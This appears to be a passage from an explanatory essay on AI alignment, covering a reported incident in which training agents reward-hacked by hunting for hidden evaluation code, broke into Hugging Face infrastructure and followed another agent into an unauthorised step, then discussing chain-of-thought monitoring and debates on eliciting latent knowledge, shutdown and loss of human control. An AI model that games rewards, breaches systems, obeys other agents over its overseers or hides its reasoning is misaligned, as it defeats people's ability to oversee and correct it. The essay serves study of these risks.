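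The agents in this incident were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, so it is at most indirect evidence about rewards learned from human preferences. It is most clearly relevant to reward hacking. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and that training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says this may have led the model to try similar things in the July tests. If so, the agents learned habits from a reward that ignored how they reached a result, and those habits carried over to new situations. A reward model that scored only the result could have the same effect.

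That explanation comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigation did not cover the training history, and nobody has trained the same model without the reinforced cheating for comparison. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

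In one later comparison using the same kind of test, OpenAI found that a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. An agent's instructions and setting can therefore change its behaviour a great deal, even when its training stays the same. It is less clear whether such instructions would still work for agents running for days under pressure from other agents. In the incident, one agent hesitated over an unauthorised step but went ahead after another agent told it to.

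### From rating answers to watching agents

Since the incident, OpenAI has been expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, whereas under a simple pass-or-fail reward, an agent with an impossible task can get a reward only by cheating.

The new rewards can also encourage an agent to give up on tasks it could solve. Suppose it earns 1 point for solving a task and 0.5 for reporting that the task is impossible. On an impossible task, cheating that works 10% of the time earns 0.1 on average, so the agent does better to make that report. But on a hard task that it could solve 40% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, so the agent also does better by giving up. The grader must therefore know which tasks are impossible. METR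 notes that this is not always easy to determine for the tasks in the July tests, whose designers had included some impossible ones by mistake. Judging how an agent works gives OpenAI some of the information that a pass-or-fail check leaves out, but OpenAI must again rely on judgements that may be wrong.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of *chains of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For the most capable models, it requires monitoring of all tool use. Automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

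People then see only the cases that a monitor flags, much as Google DeepMind's raters saw only the sentences that an AI rater was unsure about. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of such behaviour, so this was an easier test than an unfamiliar failure would be.

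Monitoring also depends on the model's reasoning being readable and matching what the model goes on to do. METR's investigators were sometimes unsure what parts of the agents' reasoning meant. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Developers could reward models for reasoning that a monitor rates as clear and harmless, but this might train models to produce reasoning that only looks clear and harmless.

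## Arguments about steering systems that no person can follow

In nearly all of the experiments described so far, somebody knew the right answers. Nobody can yet run such a test on a system whose plans no available expert can understand, so the only evidence about that case is arguments. These arguments depend on premises about how AI systems learn, how fast they improve and how well people can check their work. Researchers can already test some of these premises.

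### Ability without motivation

Christiano posed the steering problem in 2014. He supposed that AI research had succeeded, and asked whether a programmer with black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities could write a program "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities". Black-box access means the programmer can use an ability without seeing how it works. For example, a black box might estimate the probability of any statement, and never do predictably worse than a particular person, whom Christiano calls Hugh.

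The program is as useful as Hugh if any project that relies on copies of Hugh could use the program instead without needing much more time, money or human labour, and without significant side effects. Hugh is well motivated if he wants the user's project to succeed.

Christiano separates ability from motivation because only ability has a clear test. Researchers can define good prediction exactly, but nobody can define what it means to be as useful as possible, and even a computer of unlimited speed would not obviously solve that problem. For example, a human organiser who cares about an academic conference can run it without defining a good conference. If a capable system had to run it, a written definition would leave things out, and a system that imitated successful organisers could never do better than they did. A system that maximised attendees' satisfaction ratings would do whatever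 raised the ratings, which is the weakness of RLHF.

In *The state of the steering problem*, an early progress report on Arbital, Christiano thought he had a reasonable candidate solution for a system that can answer any precise question as well as a person can. For a reinforcement learner, which is closest to the systems developers now train, his candidate was only "superficially plausible", and he had little idea whether it would work.

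The definition also has no standard of comparison above human level, because no Hugh has those abilities. Christiano instead proposes that the system should work towards its owner's interests and be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build from the same abilities. A developer can't meet that standard by limiting the system to plans people understand.

### Trusting a plan or refusing it

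Christiano illustrates this with an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and permanently give up a large share of what the system could do. Refusal is also hard to sustain, because competitors who approve such plans will pull ahead.

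The choice isn't always this hard. People lose little by trying an accelerator design if a bad one would simply fail to work. If they can state exactly what the design must achieve, a program may be able to check a proof that it does, as Lean checks proofs in mathematics. The dilemma remains for plans whose harms are irreversible, hidden or slow to appear.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that people could not work out the effects of any plan powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, because such a plan would use facts they don't know. He reasons that if people could foresee everything a system's plan would do, the system would have to be much weaker than people in that field. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this argument probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every area of research and development, checking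 an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

Christiano's list of difficulties in the same post includes tricks that people would miss however long they studied a proposed action. He says that his research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong, and that he expects much of humanity's chance of survival to come from easier cases. His claim about checking is therefore a reason to expect many plans to be manageable, but it doesn't identify which ones.

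### Approving steps instead of outcomes

One answer is to reward a system for steps that a person would approve in advance, whatever they lead to. In Christiano's version, the system estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A recent version, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the system on a person's judgment of whether each action is good. It aims to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps (David Lindner of Google DeepMind, interviewed in Filan 2025).

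Suppose an AI system first chooses how to store a factory's safety records and later reports on the factory's safety. If it stores the records openly, its report scores 6. If it picks a format that nobody can search, inspectors miss some accidents and the report scores 9. Training on outcomes credits the storage choice with the report's score, so it reinforces the unsearchable format. In training on approval, a supervisor rates the storage format before any report exists, and might give the open format 8 and the unsearchable one 2. The report's score doesn't affect that rating, so training never rewards the system for setting up a misleading report.

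This approach limits the system's performance. If an unfamiliar format would be better for everyone but the supervisor can't see why, she rates it low and the system doesn't use it. Christiano accepts that the quality of such decisions is limited by whichever is less capable, the system or the supervisor. He proposes making the supervisor more capable as the system improves, which is the purpose of iterated amplification.

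In return, he expects mistakes to be milder. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, the system behaves carelessly and Hugh soon notices, whereas a system pursuing a wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error. Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the system is 99% sure that a bridge will hold, and Hugh knows whether it will. If he rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the system drives across. If he instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.999, so the system takes the detour.

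Using approval changes what people judge, but a model that predicts their approval still has to extrapolate from a limited set of judgements. In an account on Arbital, Christiano describes Yudkowsky's objection that such a model might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, with its own version of that quantity, and then take actions that kill its users. People would reject those actions at once if asked, so the model fails by mispredicting approval in a state its training data did not cover.

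### Asking the system what it knows

The system that designed the accelerator may contain the information that would settle whether the design is dangerous. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such information.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the vault's complicated defences, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose video scores best. Those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. Similarly,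 OpenAI's simulated hand seemed to its raters to be grasping an object, but it only looked that way from their viewpoint.

More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might defeat those too, and the owner would have to keep improving her cameras to stay ahead of her own security system. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict what a tampered camera will show, so the researchers consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

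People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, such as clumsy thefts. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
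|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty stand | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and doctors the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates the direct translator from the human simulator, and people would label it wrongly. If such cases get into the training data, training favours the simulator. For example, if raters are fooled in five of 1,000 cases, the direct translator's answers differ from five of the labels, while the simulator's match them all.

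Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a way of training the reporter, and another describes a situation, however unlikely, in which that method would fail. A counterexample proves that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but doesn't show how often it would fail. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce a direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

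Christiano's 2022 post gives reasons to doubt this. A capable predictor already contains a model of people, which training can easily reuse to predict their answers. Even without such a model, learning what a person would say may be simpler than translating from concepts that no human has. He adds that most known methods seem to work only for questions that people could answer with far more computing power.

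The 2021 report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, but people still disagree about whether a model's preferences concern the world itself or only how it looks. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one reader wrote that no publicly known technique gives good reason to think they concern the world itself. Another replied that newer models less often delete a program's tests to make it appear to pass. That is real progress, but developers could see the deleted tests, so these cases are like the clumsy thefts in the vault example, which both reporters describe correctly.

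### Handing the research to AI

Jan Leike proposes that people supervise a less capable system and have it work on the hardest problem. In 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever announced an OpenAI team that would build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He has since moved to Anthropic and still favours the approach.

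Leike (2026) argues in *Alignment is not solved* that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, a system as good as people at research could too. People can read that system's work because it is in their own field. They therefore need only a system that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well.

The weak point is judging the research. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, acknowledged that nobody has reliable labels for good alignment research, and relied on research being easier to evaluate than to do. He also described an OpenAI experiment on school mathematics. An honest model learned to solve problems and convince a small checking model, a sneaky one learned to make wrong solutions convincing, and the checker learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the honest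 model's answers more accurately. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, people became less accurate. But training the model to be easy to check left its performance well below what it could otherwise reach.

In his January 2026 post, Leike was more optimistic than ever. Automated audits had found successive Claude models better aligned, and Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. But he said that alignment was still "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what models produced. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that lack clear answers, with little progress. He thought automated research could go ahead regardless, since progress in many areas can be measured, for example by the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments.

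That measure requires correct labels, which researchers lack for the systems they most need to align. Later in 2026, AI systems wrote mathematical proofs that outside experts could not follow, so the easy conditions had already started to disappear in at least one field.

A reader of Leike's post also objected that AI systems doing research would make correlated errors. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models tend to make the same ones. The reader added that research depends on small judgements at every stage, such as which result to plot or which oddity to investigate, so people couldn't check the doubtful ones separately. Leike's plan could still work despite this objection, but each system could look competent while all of them passed the same mistake on to a more powerful one.

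### Systems that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes changing the system's objective to satisfying people's preferences. The system would start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them. Such a system has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want.

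Suppose a system estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The system does better by first asking a person who always knows whether the plan is good, because she approves it in the good case and stops it in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

This depends on the person's judgement. If she judges correctly only 70% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5, and the system does better by acting without her. In this example, the system gains from asking only if she is right more than 80% of the time. Uncertainty therefore gives less support for human control when people find it hard to judge outcomes. Russell's approach also needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed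 cannot be learned from behaviour alone. A system with a wrong model of people's mistakes could become confident about the wrong preferences and stop gaining anything from asking.

### What people would want on reflection

People's choices could also be a poor guide because the people are mistaken. Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligence the goal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes then agreed.

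In principle, this would handle outcomes that no living person could judge. But nobody can observe the extrapolated wishes, and the result may depend on how the extrapolation runs. A year of reading alone and a year of arguing with friends might lead the same person to different views. In a progress report on Arbital, Christiano defined a mistake as a judgement that someone would change after enough thought and explanation. An alternative is to find the fault in the reasoning that led to the judgement, but he didn't see how to do that even with a perfect model of the person and unlimited time to think.

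Yudkowsky himself no longer considers extrapolated volition workable for a first powerful system. In *AGI Ruin*, he says that what developers would have to teach is too complicated to get right on the first attempt, and that a system built to act on it would not accept later correction. He thinks building a system that does accept correction is slightly more feasible but still likely to fail, because being switched off interferes with almost any goal. His institute tried and failed to write a formula for a system that would let people switch it off. Christiano considers that failure weak evidence, since very few people had worked on the problem.

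Researchers still use the idea of extrapolated volition when they discuss current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, says that choosing between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be a close call. No experiment could settle this, because nobody can carry out the extrapolation for either.

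### From safe situations to dangerous ones

*AGI Ruin* also contains Yudkowsky's main argument against learning from human feedback. Developers cannot let a system try to take over the world, see whether it succeeds, and label the attempt as bad. They have to train it in settings where failure is survivable, then rely on it in settings where failure would not be. A more capable system in a dangerous setting has options that earlier systems lacked and a real chance of defeating its operators. So its good behaviour has to carry over to situations very unlike those in training.

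He expects ability to carry over better than good behaviour. A system that misunderstands physics makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them. But if a system's goal matches the intended one on every training example and differs elsewhere, training does not correct the difference. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Their abilities extended to reaching the Moon, but they also invented contraception to avoid having children. He adds that a system trained on human ratings would learn the raters' systematic errors.

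In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt. He also thinks there is probably no reward that he would be happy for an arbitrarily capable system to maximise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about rewards that become smarter in parallel with the system, which excludes a reward model fitted once to human comparisons and never updated.

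He argues that developers train continuously as ability rises, so each system differs only a little from the last and there is no single drastic leap. Developers can also reproduce failures on a small scale, including deliberate deception, and study them before the stakes are high. Large projects will probably combine many small tasks with quick feedback, so no system has to go straight from safe exercises to building an unprecedented technology. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than evolution, because breeders choose the traits they want. In his view, people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the current range of human behaviour, though this might not hold far beyond it.

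The 2026 reassessment of Yudkowsky's essay applies Christiano's point to current models. Techniques that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to handle the difference between each model and the next. One reader objected that this assumes the system makes no drastic move before its developers update their defences. Another pointed out that developers' checks partly rely on models being unable to hide misbehaviour, which becomes less certain as models improve.

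Small steps help only if developers can see the failures at each step. In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, training on each year's tasks corrected that year's failures and left the next year's unchanged. A developer could correct any number of such failures if each were visible and survivable, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only one failure that is neither visible nor survivable. Christiano's reply therefore weakens the case that disaster is nearly certain, but it doesn't establish that gradual training is safe.

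The size of the steps also depends on the speed of progress. One commenter in the same discussion reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow transition, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. If progress is faster than that, developers will have less time between systems to label new behaviour and study failures.

### Keeping control after a first success

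Even if a developer uses one of these approaches to build a system that does what people want, later systems must do so too. If each new generation independently has a 99% chance of preserving this property, the chance of no failures is 61% over 50 generations and 37% over 100. People could repair some failures, but only if they notice them and still have the power to act.

Christiano doubts that they would. In 2021 he told Filan that he expected failure to look like the world drifting off course while people understood less and less of it. He compared humanity to a rich man who gives orders to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can't find out who is responsible. If 100 billion AI systems worked alongside 10 billion people, nobody else could do the systems' work as efficiently. By the time people wanted to replace the systems, the systems might control the means of doing so.

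Dependence can begin earlier, when people rely on AI systems to describe their options. Suppose an AI system draws up three transport plans and summarises each one, and a mayor reads the summaries and chooses a plan. Her choice shows which summary she prefers. According to the theory of raters who see only part of what happened, training on such choices favours plans that look good in summaries. The mayor can catch a misleading summary while she has staff who can examine the plans. If she lets those staff go because the summaries have always been reliable, she will have no way to tell if they stop being reliable.

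Preference data also records the values of the people who supplied it. A reward fitted to comparisons made in 1800 would have preserved the raters' views on slavery and on who may vote. Collecting new comparisons avoids this, but by then AI systems may have influenced what people value. If most people come to prefer an AI companion to human friends, their choices will accurately reflect the change, but can't alone show whether people have learned something about themselves or been worn down by persuasion.

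Christiano told Filan that he was scared of society going down a bad path even if AI systems do what people ask. Such a society would necessarily be happy with where it ended up, and nobody outside could tell it to try again. If he learned that humanity would reach different views of what is good with AI than without it, he would not know which views to trust.

A system whose overseer approves each step can accept a new overseer whenever the current one agrees, so the values that guide it can change over time. This also means that someone who wanted control could gain it over all later decisions by persuading the overseer once to hand over the role.
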